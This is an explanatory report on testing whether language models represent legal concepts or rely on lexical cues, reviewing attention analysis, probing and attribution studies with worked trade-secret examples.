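# Do Language Models Represent Legal Concepts or Rely on Lexical Cues, and How Can This Be Tested?

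## What is the difference between representing a legal concept and recognising its wording?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People now use such models to answer legal questions, summarise judgments and sort case files, and many of the answers are right. A model may reach a right answer by tracking what the law requires and whether the facts satisfy it, or by responding to words that usually accompany that answer, roughly as a student can pass a multiple-choice test by noticing that the longest option tends to be correct.

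A model that represents a legal concept and one that only recognises its wording can give the same answer. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives an example from trade-secret law, which protects confidential business information. A model may connect a passage with reverse engineering (working out how a product is made by examining it) because the passage describes a product whose secret can be discovered by inspecting it. It may also do so because the phrasing is familiar, or because reverse engineering often comes up in that commercial setting. The difference shows only when the wording doesn't match the facts, for example when a client describes a situation without using the usual terms.

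### Rules, elements and factors

A legal rule attaches a consequence to a set of conditions, called elements. In the United States, roughly, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because competitors lack it. If either element is missing, the information is not a trade secret, however clearly the other is met.

Legal rules often state their elements in terms of art, expressions whose legal meaning differs from the everyday one. In contract law, "consideration" means what one party gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise, not thoughtfulness towards others. Courts have spent decades deciding which locks, passwords and confidentiality agreements are enough to count as "reasonable steps", even though the phrase looks like plain English. A legal concept, such as "security measures" or "assault", is a category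 that connects kinds of fact to legal consequences.

Lawyers also argue from typical fact patterns that favour one side, which researchers in AI and law call factors. These sit between the raw facts and the elements. Two programs made this idea precise. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, the subject of his 1991 book, described trade-secret disputes along "dimensions", respects in which the facts can favour one party or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO, presented in 1997 as a tool for teaching students to argue from cases, organised such patterns into a catalogue of 26 factors. Zhang and Ashley list 13 that favour the plaintiff (the company that complains of losing its secret) and 13 that favour the defendant. For example, F6 applies when the plaintiff adopted concrete security measures and favours the plaintiff, while F19 applies when the plaintiff adopted none and favours the defendant.

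A factor is weaker than an element because other facts can outweigh it. If a company disclosed its information to the defendant during negotiations, factor F1 counts against the company, but it may still win if the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4).

Passages about different factors can also use very similar vocabulary. F16 is present if someone could have learned the information by reverse engineering, and F25 is present if the defendant actually did so. Anyone who relies on vocabulary will tend to confuse the two.

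A lexical cue is a word or phrase that tends to occur with a particular answer, so a model can use it to guess the answer without applying the rule. "Reverse-engineered" is a fairly good cue for F25, but it is also a cue for F16, so a model that relies on it may confuse the two.

### Legal concepts as links

Saying what a model would have to do beyond picking up cues requires an account of what a legal concept is. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave an influential one in "Tû-Tû", published in English in 1957. Brożek reconstructs Ross's argument step by step in *On tû-tû* (2015).

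Ross imagines an island tribe that uses the word "tû-tû". Anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross then asks what the word refers to. If it refers to having done one of those three things, the rule that whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû is empty, because it means only that whoever has eaten the food has done one of the three things. If it refers to being liable to purification, the rule that whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification is empty instead. The word also cannot refer to the liability in the first rule and to the acts in the second, because its meaning would then change partway through the inference from eating to purification, and the inference would be invalid. Ross concludes that "tû-tû" is "a word devoid of any meaning whatever", and he holds that the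 same is true of "ownership", "right" and "duty".

The word is still useful, on his view, because it reduces the number of rules needed. If being tû-tû also makes a person unfit for combat and for hunting, the tribe needs six rules with the word, three leading into it and three leading out, and nine without it, one for every pair of condition and consequence. In general, *m* conditions and *n* consequences take *m* + *n* rules with a linking term and *m* × *n* without one. Giovanni Sartor notes in *Legal concepts as inferential nodes and ontological categories* (2009) that Anders Wedberg made the same observation at about the same time. Ownership is a real example, since a person can acquire it by purchase, inheritance, exchange and other routes, and it brings rights such as using, selling, lending and destroying the thing owned. With ten routes and ten rights, the word "owner" reduces a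 hundred rules to twenty.

Ross's claim that legal words let us state rules economically has held up better than his claim that they are meaningless. Brożek objects that the argument for meaninglessness would show that "totem animal" is meaningless too, as soon as the tribe has one rule about which animals are totem animals and another about what to do with them. It would even show that "food" is meaningless, given a rule that food is for sharing. Because the argument would work against any word, it doesn't show anything specific to legal words.

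Lindahl and Odelstad (2006) draw a milder conclusion in *Open and closed intermediaries in normative systems*. They describe terms such as "owner" and "contract" as vehicles of inference between legal grounds and legal consequences. They insist that such a term has meaning, even though it has no independent meaning. Its meaning consists in the rules that tie it to facts and to consequences. This account is enough for this report, and it does not depend on whether rights exist.

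If a legal concept links facts to legal consequences, representing it takes more than storing a word. Different facts that meet the concept's conditions must lead to the same internal state, as eating the chief's food and killing a totem animal both lead to tû-tû. The model must be able to use that state to work out every consequence the law attaches to the concept. Facts that fail the conditions must not lead to that state, even if their wording suggests that they should.

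A system with nine separate rules and a system with a link in the middle give identical answers on every case the rules list, so right answers on familiar cases cannot show which system produced them. The two may differ on a new case. Brożek imagines someone who has killed an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. None of the nine rules covers this case. The notion of tû-tû already covers both totem animals and the chief's food, so it gives the elders some guidance, and they would probably order the purification. Changing the link would also alter all the consequences at once, while changing one of the nine rules would alter only one.

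Sartor's *Legal concepts as inferential nodes and ontological categories* distinguishes understanding a concept from accepting that its inferences hold in a particular legal system. A reader can understand "tû-tû" without thinking that anybody ought to be purified. A model that wrongly answers a question about trade secrets might therefore lack the concept, or it might have the concept but be mistaken about which law applies.

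### Four passages

Here are four invented passages about Norvale Coatings, a company suing a competitor over a paint formula. The question for each is whether Norvale left the formula unprotected (CATO's factor F19).

- A: Norvale Coatings kept its paint formula on a shared drive with no access controls. Its supplier, Teller, kept its price list in a locked safe.
- B: Norvale Coatings left its paint formula where anyone in the building could read it. Its supplier, Teller, kept its price list in a locked safe.
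- C: Norvale Coatings kept its paint formula in a locked safe. Its supplier, Teller, kept its price list on a shared drive with no access controls.
- D: Norvale Coatings kept its paint formula in a locked safe. Its supplier, Teller, left its price list where anyone in the building could read it.

The phrase "shared drive with no access controls" appears repeatedly in the passages that Zhang and Ashley had a language model write for F19, and both A and C use this usual wording. In A, it describes Norvale's formula, so the fact holds. B states legally the same fact in other words. In C, the phrase describes another firm's price list, and Norvale's formula is safe. D has neither the phrase nor the fact.

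A keyword detector answers yes whenever it finds the phrase, while a system that applies the concept answers yes whenever Norvale failed to protect the formula.

| Passage | Usual words? | Formula unprotected? | Keyword detector | System that applies the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no | no |

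The two both classify A and D correctly, but they disagree on B and C, where the keyword detector is wrong. The detector's score therefore depends on the mix of passages in the test. If 90 of a hundred passages are like A or D and ten are like B or C, it scores 90%, and a reader who sees only the score may well conclude that it understands trade-secret law. Test sets like this are probably common, because legal documents often use stock phrases.

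People also forget to write passages like C, which change the legal facts but keep the wording. Zhang and Ashley call for such passages as a next step, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

A and C contain exactly the same words, each the same number of times, and so do B and D. A program that only counts words therefore cannot tell A from C. A program that looks at pairs of neighbouring words could still tell them apart without representing the legal concept, because the word after "formula" is "on" in A and "in" in C. Four passages can illustrate the difference between concept and wording, but an experiment needs many variants of each passage.

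### The objection that law is made of words

A lawyer might object that this contrast is false, because statutes, contracts and judgments consist of words and the outcome of a case can depend on a comma. On this view, a system that is sensitive to wording is doing what lawyers do.

In some legal rules, the exact wording is itself a condition. At common law, a deed had to grant land "to B and his heirs" to pass on full ownership. Without "and his heirs", B got the land only for life. Legal terms also get their content from other legal language. Sartor (2009) argues in *Understanding and applying legal concepts* that a legal system gives its terms meaning by embedding them in norms, which fits the account of concepts as links.

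But a word can appear in a passage without playing its role in a legal rule. A clerk who quotes "to B and his heirs" in a letter conveys no land. The phrase has its legal effect when a landowner uses it in a deed, and a reader has to apply the rule about deeds to recognise this.

Two examples in Sartor's *Legal concepts as inferential nodes and ontological categories* show how a legal concept can differ from its wording in ordinary interpretation. One might argue that catching frogs counts as fishing under a ban on fishing, if the ban is meant to protect the area's aquatic animals from serious human interference. This is like case B, since the concept applies without the expected word. One might also argue that a computer storing a temporary copy of a file to speed up access does not engage in the "reproduction" that copyright law forbids without permission. This is close to case C, since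 the word fits the act in its everyday sense but the legal category excludes it. Lawyers can disagree about both examples, but their disagreement is about the purpose of the rules, which counting words would not settle.

Some words predict an outcome without being a legal ground for it. Suppose that in some collection of judgments, most of the companies that lost on security measures happened to be software firms. The word "software" would then predict losing, but it would not work as a legal argument. Similarly, a judge who has already decided that a company was careless may describe the facts with words like "merely" and "lax", and a model trained on that description can learn to predict the result from the judge's tone. "Shared drive with no access controls" is a harder case because it does state a ground when it describes the plaintiff's secret. Only passages like C can show whether a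 model treats the phrase as a ground or as a cue.

The contrast between A and C holds even if, as one might further object, a system trained only on text has only words to go on. A and C differ in which description attaches to which company's document, and that relation is entirely within the text. We can therefore ask whether a language model's answers follow the relation without settling whether the model can refer to real paint.

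### Four claims about a model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a stack of layers updates in turn. One of the small models that Zhang and Ashley study has 28 layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its activation. Each layer includes a step called attention, in which each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much it takes from each. Since A and C contain the same words, the model can tell them apart only through the order of the words and the information that attention moves between them. To do so, it has to connect "locked safe" to "formula" somewhere in its layers.

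*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "representation" to mean an internal part of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern of numbers that carries the information, from the content, which is what the pattern is about. One question it raises about content is whether language models represent facts about real-world entities or merely properties of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) adopts three conditions from the philosophical literature for an activation to count as a representation: it carries information about the thing in question, it influences the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent that thing.

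The last condition is useful here. An internal state might switch on for passages A and C. If its content is "this company left its secret unprotected", it is wrong about C, but if its content is "the phrase about the shared drive is present", it is right about both. Researchers can find such a state easily enough, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which content it has.

People who say that a model "has" a legal concept may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

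1. The model answers correctly.
2. An outside observer can read the information from the model's activations.
3. The model's answers follow the concept when the wording varies.
4. The information causes the answers.

Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may reveal little about whether a model represents a concept, since the keyword detector scored 90%. Millière and Buckner give an example from 2023. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early large model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on puzzles about other people's false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the puzzles that kept the same kind of inference, and performance dropped sharply. Wrong answers can also mislead. People make mistakes on things they understand perfectly well, and some errors by a model likewise do not prove that it lacks the ability.

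Researchers test whether information can be read from a model's activations by training a separate classifier on them and checking its predictions on new passages. Zhang and Ashley could read all 26 factors this way, but their passages did not separate the factors from the wording. Even if they had, the classifier's success would not show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner give the example of a pond into which someone has thrown block letters. A person with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent it.

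A model whose answers follow the concept across wordings answers yes to B and no to C, and does so consistently across many versions. This claim is about behaviour and is much more demanding than general accuracy. It does not specify the mechanism, so a model relying on a long enough list of cues might pass for a while. It also does not depend on anyone having found the relevant activations, so the four claims do not quite form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it.

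Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner adopt an account on which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. A researcher can therefore run the model on passage A, alter the activations that seem to encode "unprotected", and check whether the answer changes from yes to no. If it doesn't, the information was present in the activations but the model didn't use it to answer. If it does, something in those activations affected the answer, but it could be a detector for the phrase "shared drive". Intervening on passage B is more informative because that phrase never occurs there.

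## What does a model's attention to legal terms show?

A model can tell passages A and C apart only if attention connects each description to the right company's document, so attention is an obvious place to look for legal concepts. It is also easy to examine, because a model computes attention weights whenever it reads a text, and a researcher can print them without training anything. If training on legal text teaches a model a legal concept, we might expect the model to attend more to the words that express it. Ho (2024), in *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, tested this on a general model and two versions of it with legal training.

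### Measuring attention to a phrase

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned weights. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the other token is. The head turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to average the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

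$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

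In an invented example, one attention head processes the sentence "Norvale took reasonable steps", with one token per word. The scaled scores of "steps" against the four words are 0.69, 0, 1.39 and 1.10. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 2, 1, 4 and 3. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which form the last row of this table of the head's weights.

| Attention from | to "Norvale" | to "took" | to "reasonable" | to "steps" |
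|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norvale" | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| "took" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| "reasonable" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| "steps" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

To find the share of a head's attention that falls on a phrase, we add up the weights in the phrase's columns and divide by the sum of all the weights. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used this measure to see whether heads in GPT-2, an early language model, favoured particular parts of speech. For a marked phrase in one text it is

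$$P(\text{phrase})=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[j\in\text{phrase}]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if token $j$ belongs to the phrase and 0 otherwise. "Reasonable steps" receives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 out of 4, a share of 0.30. If further training changed the last row to 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the share would be 1.3 out of 4, or 0.325, a shift of +0.025.

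"Norvale" receives 2.1 out of 4, partly because it comes first and every later word can attend to it. This makes it hard to compare attention shares for phrases at different places in a text. Comparing two models on the same phrase in the same text avoids this problem.

### Ho's comparison of a general and a legal model

Ho compared Mistral 7B, a general model with about seven billion parameters, with two legal models built from it. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B trained further on 30 billion tokens, mostly US, EU and UK legislation and case law. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is the Base version trained further on instructions, some of them legal. All three models have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so Ho could compare the 1,024 heads one by one. These models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

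The test used seven passages, each with one marked phrase that earlier researchers had labelled. Six passages come from Indian statutes and one describes a theft from a van in the Czech Republic. The labels mostly describe a phrase's function in a legal text. "Workman" is labelled a definiendum (a term the statute defines), "Adjudicating Authority" a role, and "notice of retrenchment" (which concerns the dismissal of surplus workers) an evidence object. Ho calls all of these legal concepts, but most of the labels are looser than a concept such as "security measures", which links kinds of fact to consequences.

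Legal training often changed the shares very little. For four of the seven phrases (fact elements, evidence object, definiendum and role), the mean shift across a layer's heads rarely fell outside −0.01 to +0.01. For some phrases, the share rose slightly in the early layers and fell in the later ones.

Ho also reports the skewness of the shifts across the 1,024 heads, which measures whether their distribution has a longer tail on one side of its mean. Skewness is negative if a few heads lost far more attention than the average head did, and positive if a few gained far more.

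| Label of the marked phrase | Skewness, Base against Mistral | Skewness, Instruct against Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | −0.33 | +0.39 |
| Definiendum | −1.69 | +0.27 |
| Evidence object | −1.65 | +0.60 |
| Permissible action | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| Prohibitory action | +1.14 | +1.33 |
| Role | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| Fact elements | −0.77 | −0.23 |

Six of the seven values for the Base model are negative. The exception is the prohibitory action, from a rule against driving without a licence, where both versions have a clearly positive skew. Ho concludes from the negative values that training on legal text diverted attention from most legal concepts, and that instruction training partly reversed this.

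Skewness alone can't support that conclusion, because it describes the shape of a distribution around its mean, not the mean itself. If attention rises by 0.01 in each of nine heads and falls by 0.05 in a tenth, the average change is a rise of 0.004, yet the skewness is about −2.7. The negative values are compatible with a small rise in attention to the phrase and large losses in a few heads.

Ho then looked at individual heads. In one head of Mistral's layer 3, the words "was", "given" and "to" attend strongly to "notice". Ho suggests that this may capture the legal point that a notice takes effect by being served on someone. These links were weaker in SaulLM-Instruct. More generally, legal training strengthened or weakened patterns that Mistral already had, and Ho found no new pattern that matched a whole legal phrase. In "notice of retrenchment", training altered attention to "notice"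 and "of" but not to "ret", "rench" and "ment", the tokens that make up "retrenchment". In "Adjudicating Authority", one head in layer 28 attended more to "jud" but not to the rest. Ho infers that what the models learned from legal text does not match legal concepts as people define them.

The reading of the layer 3 head is speculative. "Notice" is the grammatical subject of "was given to", and the same head might link "parcel" to those words just as strongly in "the parcel was given to the workman". Ho did not test ordinary phrases for comparison, or a version of Mistral with the same amount of further training on non-legal text. Without these controls, and with one passage per label, it is hard to tell whether any of the shifts has to do with law.

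### One token can carry a phrase

Ho's inference assumes that a model with the concept would attend to all of the phrase's tokens. But attention to one token can bring in information about several, because that token's vector already contains information from the tokens before it.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) shows this for copying. When a model repeats a text containing "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into three tokens, the heads that copy token by token attend to "window", the next token to be copied. Other heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, and copy the word as a unit. To check that the two groups have different functions, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with average values. Without the whole-word heads, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms but could still copy nonsense strings. Without the token-by-token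 heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. Three of the four models tested behaved this way, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how the last token of a split word comes to represent the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, its attention to the word's earlier tokens is unusually high in layers 1 and 2. By layer 4 it is lower than the attention from unsplit words to the tokens before them, presumably because the model has assembled the word by then. We would therefore expect low attention to "ret" and "rench" in later layers if the model had recognised "retrenchment".

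This doesn't show that the model represents the legal concept in Ho's example. The token that could carry the whole phrase is the last one, "ment", and legal training didn't change attention to it. "Notice" comes before "of retrenchment", so its vector can't draw on those words, although it may reflect two earlier mentions of retrenchment in the passage. Ho's observation is also about changes in attention, and Mistral may already have attended to "ment" enough before legal training. Testing whether the concept is there would require examining what the vector at "ment" contains, which attention weights don't show.

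Full attention to a phrase would not show that the concept is present either, because the keyword detector could work the same way. A head that attended to every token of "shared drive with no access controls" would do so in both A and C, although Norvale's formula is unprotected only in A.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model on instructions not to use a certain word and compared the cases in which it obeyed with those in which it used the word anyway. In the group of prompts with most of the failures, the banned word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The meaning of a legal text can also depend on a negation, as in "took no reasonable steps", and these nearly equal figures suggest that attention to the "no" may not show whether the model took it into account.

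### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had debated the general question of what attention shows five years before Ho's study. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the common practice of presenting attention weights as reasons for a prediction. They found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word's vector changes slightly. They also found that very different weights could produce the same prediction. If a film review gets the same rating whether the model attends to "brilliant" or to "and", it seems odd to say that "brilliant" explains the rating.

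Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlation but disputed the argument from alternative weights. They argued that an alternative explanation does not make the original one false. Jain and Wallace had altered a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce such weights. They also pointed out that a yes-or-no classifier reduces a whole text to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

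They ran their own tests on older networks that read a text word by word and have a single attention layer just before the answer. In one, they fixed the attention weights so that every word counted equally. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so the attention weights there could explain little about the networks' answers. On hospital notes about diabetes, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false detections, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

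Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, which supports Jain and Wallace, but the new weights were less useful outside the model that produced them. They passed both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights had identified words that matter for the task. On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones.

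Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a human reader, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its output. Attention to "notice" in a passage about notices is a plausible explanation but may not be a faithful one, and a claim about legal concepts requires faithfulness.

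According to Kadem and Zheng's review, researchers responded by treating attention patterns as hypotheses and testing them by changing the model. An early result was that removing the heads with the highest attention weights did not necessarily do the most damage. Legal applications have adopted part of this approach. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the sentences with the highest attention as an explanation of why a model predicts that a statute applies, then checks the explanation by deleting those sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

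Two papers from 2026 suggest that attention is a fair guide to which words matter in a text overall, but a poor guide to what the model does with them. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) added up the attention each token receives from all heads, giving more weight to heads that pass on more information from that token. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.635 with a ranking by each token's influence on the model's outputs. This is well above what Jain and Wallace's result would suggest, but it concerns influence on every next-word prediction in a document, not on one legal answer.

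They also compared the rankings across 67 models. On average, a model's ranking for a document had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus ranking for that document, and 0.02 with their consensus ranking for a different document. Which tokens receive attention therefore depends mostly on the text. Agreement was highest between a model and a version trained from it, and SaulLM was trained from Mistral. We should therefore expect shifts about as small as those Ho found, however much law SaulLM had learned.

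Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. Predictions in GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve, a larger Llama model may have got slightly worse, and gains and losses in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. Removing or inserting these tokens did affect predictions, so they conclude that the tokens matter through what their vectors contain. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, not at the longer distances where they looked for an effect on predictions.

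### Attention in 92 synthetic criminal cases

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz compared attention with causal importance in a legal task. This was a five-day student project at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. They had a language model write 92 short criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, then asked other models to reason about each case and return a verdict of guilty or innocent. In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's flat. The law presumes an intent to sell at 28 grams, but he claimed to have bought in bulk for himself.

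The students used Thought Anchors, a method other researchers had developed on mathematical problems. It replaces one sentence of the model's written reasoning with a different sentence sampled from the model, lets the model continue, and repeats this many times. A sentence is important if replacing it often changes the verdict. The students applied the method to the 18 cases in which the model had reached three to seven guilty verdicts in ten runs. The most important sentences usually restated facts of the case, whereas in mathematics they had laid out a plan for the solution or expressed doubt.

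Most of the important sentences received less attention than average. Recent sentences got most of the attention whether or not they mattered. The correlation between attention and importance was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sentence that gave the verdict did not attend especially to the important sentences either.

In a separate analysis, the students deleted a sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. Most of the effects were on the next sentence, but some were on much later sentences. In the cocaine case, deleting sentence 3 affected sentence 19. Both begin "The prosecution says" and mention "the threshold", and the students warn that the effect may come from attention heads that copy repeated words, like the token-by-token heads that Feucht and colleagues studied. Deleting a fact from the indictment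 mainly affected the sentences that restated it, so what looks like a legal inference from an earlier fact can be repetition.

To track how the verdict developed, the students also stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence, prompted it for a verdict and recorded which way it leaned. The leaning sometimes reversed near the end. They then trained probes, small networks that estimate a property from a model's activations, to predict the leaning without asking for a verdict. A probe with its own attention mechanism predicted the leaning correctly for 95% of sentences in new cases, and a linear probe did so for 72%.

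The 72% score may be no better than always giving one verdict. Some other probes scored between 23 and 33%, and the students suspect that these gave the same verdict every time. If so, always giving the opposite verdict would score between 67 and 77%. The 95% score is a better result, but the probe detects a leaning towards guilt or innocence, which a model could have because of the rule on intent or because of the word "paraphernalia". The probes also did poorly when the students applied them to judgments outside criminal law.

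The project was very small. The students ran the full resampling on only 18 cases, with 100 continuations each, and used five cases with ten continuations for a second, much smaller model. Their attention map comes from that smaller model. They used different models for different methods, and they say the correlation of 0.23 might reflect too little data.

### Restricting attention to the words that matter

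Researchers can also try to force a model's attention onto the right words instead of measuring where it falls. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a model this way in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024), starting from Legal-BERT, an earlier model trained on legal text. They had masked words one at a time and found that Legal-BERT's predictions depended heavily on punctuation and words like "the" and "of".

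Their method starts with software that extracts statements of who did what to whom, such as "the first applicant had received a supplement". From these it builds a table $A$, with a 1 for each pair of words whose combination is supposed to bear on the judgment and a 0 for every other pair. If $S$ is the table of scores before the softmax, the new scores are

$$S' = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,S\odot A$$

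where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Pairs marked 1 keep their score, and the scores of all other pairs shrink to a fraction $\alpha$ of what they were.

As written, the formula doesn't block the unwanted pairs. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes their scores 0, and since *e* to the power 0 is 1, they still receive some attention. A pair with a negative score gets more attention than before. For example, if a token scores 2 on a wanted word and −1 on an unwanted one, the unwanted word's weight rises from about 5% to 12%.

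The word "causal" also overstates what the software does. The software selects words by their grammatical role, which may exclude commas but can't identify whose secret matters under the law. It would presumably keep "shared drive" in both passage A and passage C.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. Two come from the European Court of Human Rights and involve predicting which human rights articles a state violated and which ones the applicant invoked. The third is sorting contract clauses from the LEDGAR collection by topic. The model did slightly better than Legal-BERT on all three, with an overall F1 score of 73.8 versus 72.3 on violated articles, 81.4 versus 80.6 on invoked articles, and 88.7 versus 88.2 on contract clauses. The paper's text gives the gain on violated articles as 3.8%, but its results table shows a gain of 1.5 points.

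They also made eight kinds of small change to the texts, such as masking a preposition or a punctuation mark, and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On the human rights tasks, the new model kept at least 99.8% of its predictions, but Legal-BERT had already kept at least 99.5%, so there was little room for improvement. On contracts, the new model kept between 89.7% and 99.2%, although the paper's text gives a figure of over 99% for all three tasks. The 89.7% is for masking a single word of any kind. With the same change, Legal-BERT kept 88.7% and CaseLaw-BERT, another legal model, kept 94.3%. Some of those changed predictions may be reasonable, since masking "agriculture" in a clause about agriculture removes the evidence for its topic.

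The count includes wrong predictions that stayed wrong, so a model that gave the same answer to every case would score 100%. None of the eight changes altered a fact that should have changed the judgment.

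## Which words and combinations of words produce a legal judgment?

Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but not how much each word affects its answer. Attribution methods try to measure this effect directly by scoring how much each word, or combination of words, contributes to one output, such as the answer "assault". The words that state the decisive facts about the relevant person should score highest if the model applies a legal concept, but a date, a stock phrase or somebody else's actions may score highest if it relies on lexical cues.

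### Integrated gradients

A hypothetical model gives each text a score for "assault". The score is 0 if the text contains neither "axe" nor "injured", 1 with "axe" alone, 0.5 with "injured" alone, and 3 with both. How much of the 3 is due to "axe"?

We could look at the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for "axe" and "injured", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A simple formula that matches all four scores is $F(a,b)=a+0.5b+1.5ab$. When both phrases are present, the gradient is 2.5 for "axe" and 2 for "injured". These add up to 4.5, more than the total score of 3.

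Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path instead. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that should carry no information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The rate for "axe" is $1+1.5b$, which rises from 1 to 2.5 and averages 1.75. The rate for "injured" averages 1.25. These averages are the two words' scores, and they add up to 3, the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline. The scores always sum to this difference.

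However, 1.5 of the 3 points appear only when both phrases are present, and integrated gradients gives half of that 1.5 to each phrase. Someone who sees only the scores of 1.75 and 1.25 can't tell whether the model adds up the effects of the separate phrases or responds to the combination.

A language model's inputs are embeddings, the vectors the model starts with for each token. The software scores every number in a token's embedding and adds up the scores.

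### Attribution in four older legal models

Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied integrated gradients to four models that use BERT, an architecture from 2018. Each has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. One, plain BERT, was trained only on general text. LegalBERT is BERT trained further on about 3.4 million US court decisions, and CustomLegalBERT was trained only on such decisions. The fourth, which Belew calls nlpaueb, was trained on a mixture of legislation, cases and contracts.

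One of the two tasks was to recognise sentences in which a court overrules an earlier decision. All four models had F1 scores between 0.962 and 0.970. The task looks easy, though, because lawyers selected the overruling sentences while the others were chosen at random from judgments. In one published overruling example, a court "disapprove[s] the decisions of the fourth district", while the contrasting example describes police finding a syringe in a purse. Belew found "disapproved" 141 times in the dataset. If the word and the legal act nearly always occur together, crediting "disapproved" for a model's success is consistent with the model either representing the legal concept or relying on the word.

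CaseHOLD, the other task, is harder. The model reads a passage that cites a case and chooses which of five short statements describes what the court decided in that case. BERT scored 0.620, nlpaueb 0.661, LegalBERT 0.681 and CustomLegalBERT 0.687. All four models answered 2,623 of the 5,314 test questions correctly. On another 539, exactly one model was right, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

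The attributions on CaseHOLD are hard to interpret. Most tokens scored close to zero. The "v" in case names often counted clearly against the answer, and "court" counted for it about as often as against it. BERT's scores usually added up to a negative number when it answered correctly and a positive number when it answered wrongly. Taken at face value, the negative totals would mean that the model favoured the right answer more strongly on the blank baseline than on the actual text. The choice of baseline may explain this. Belew used all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no word, and lists finding a better baseline as remaining work.

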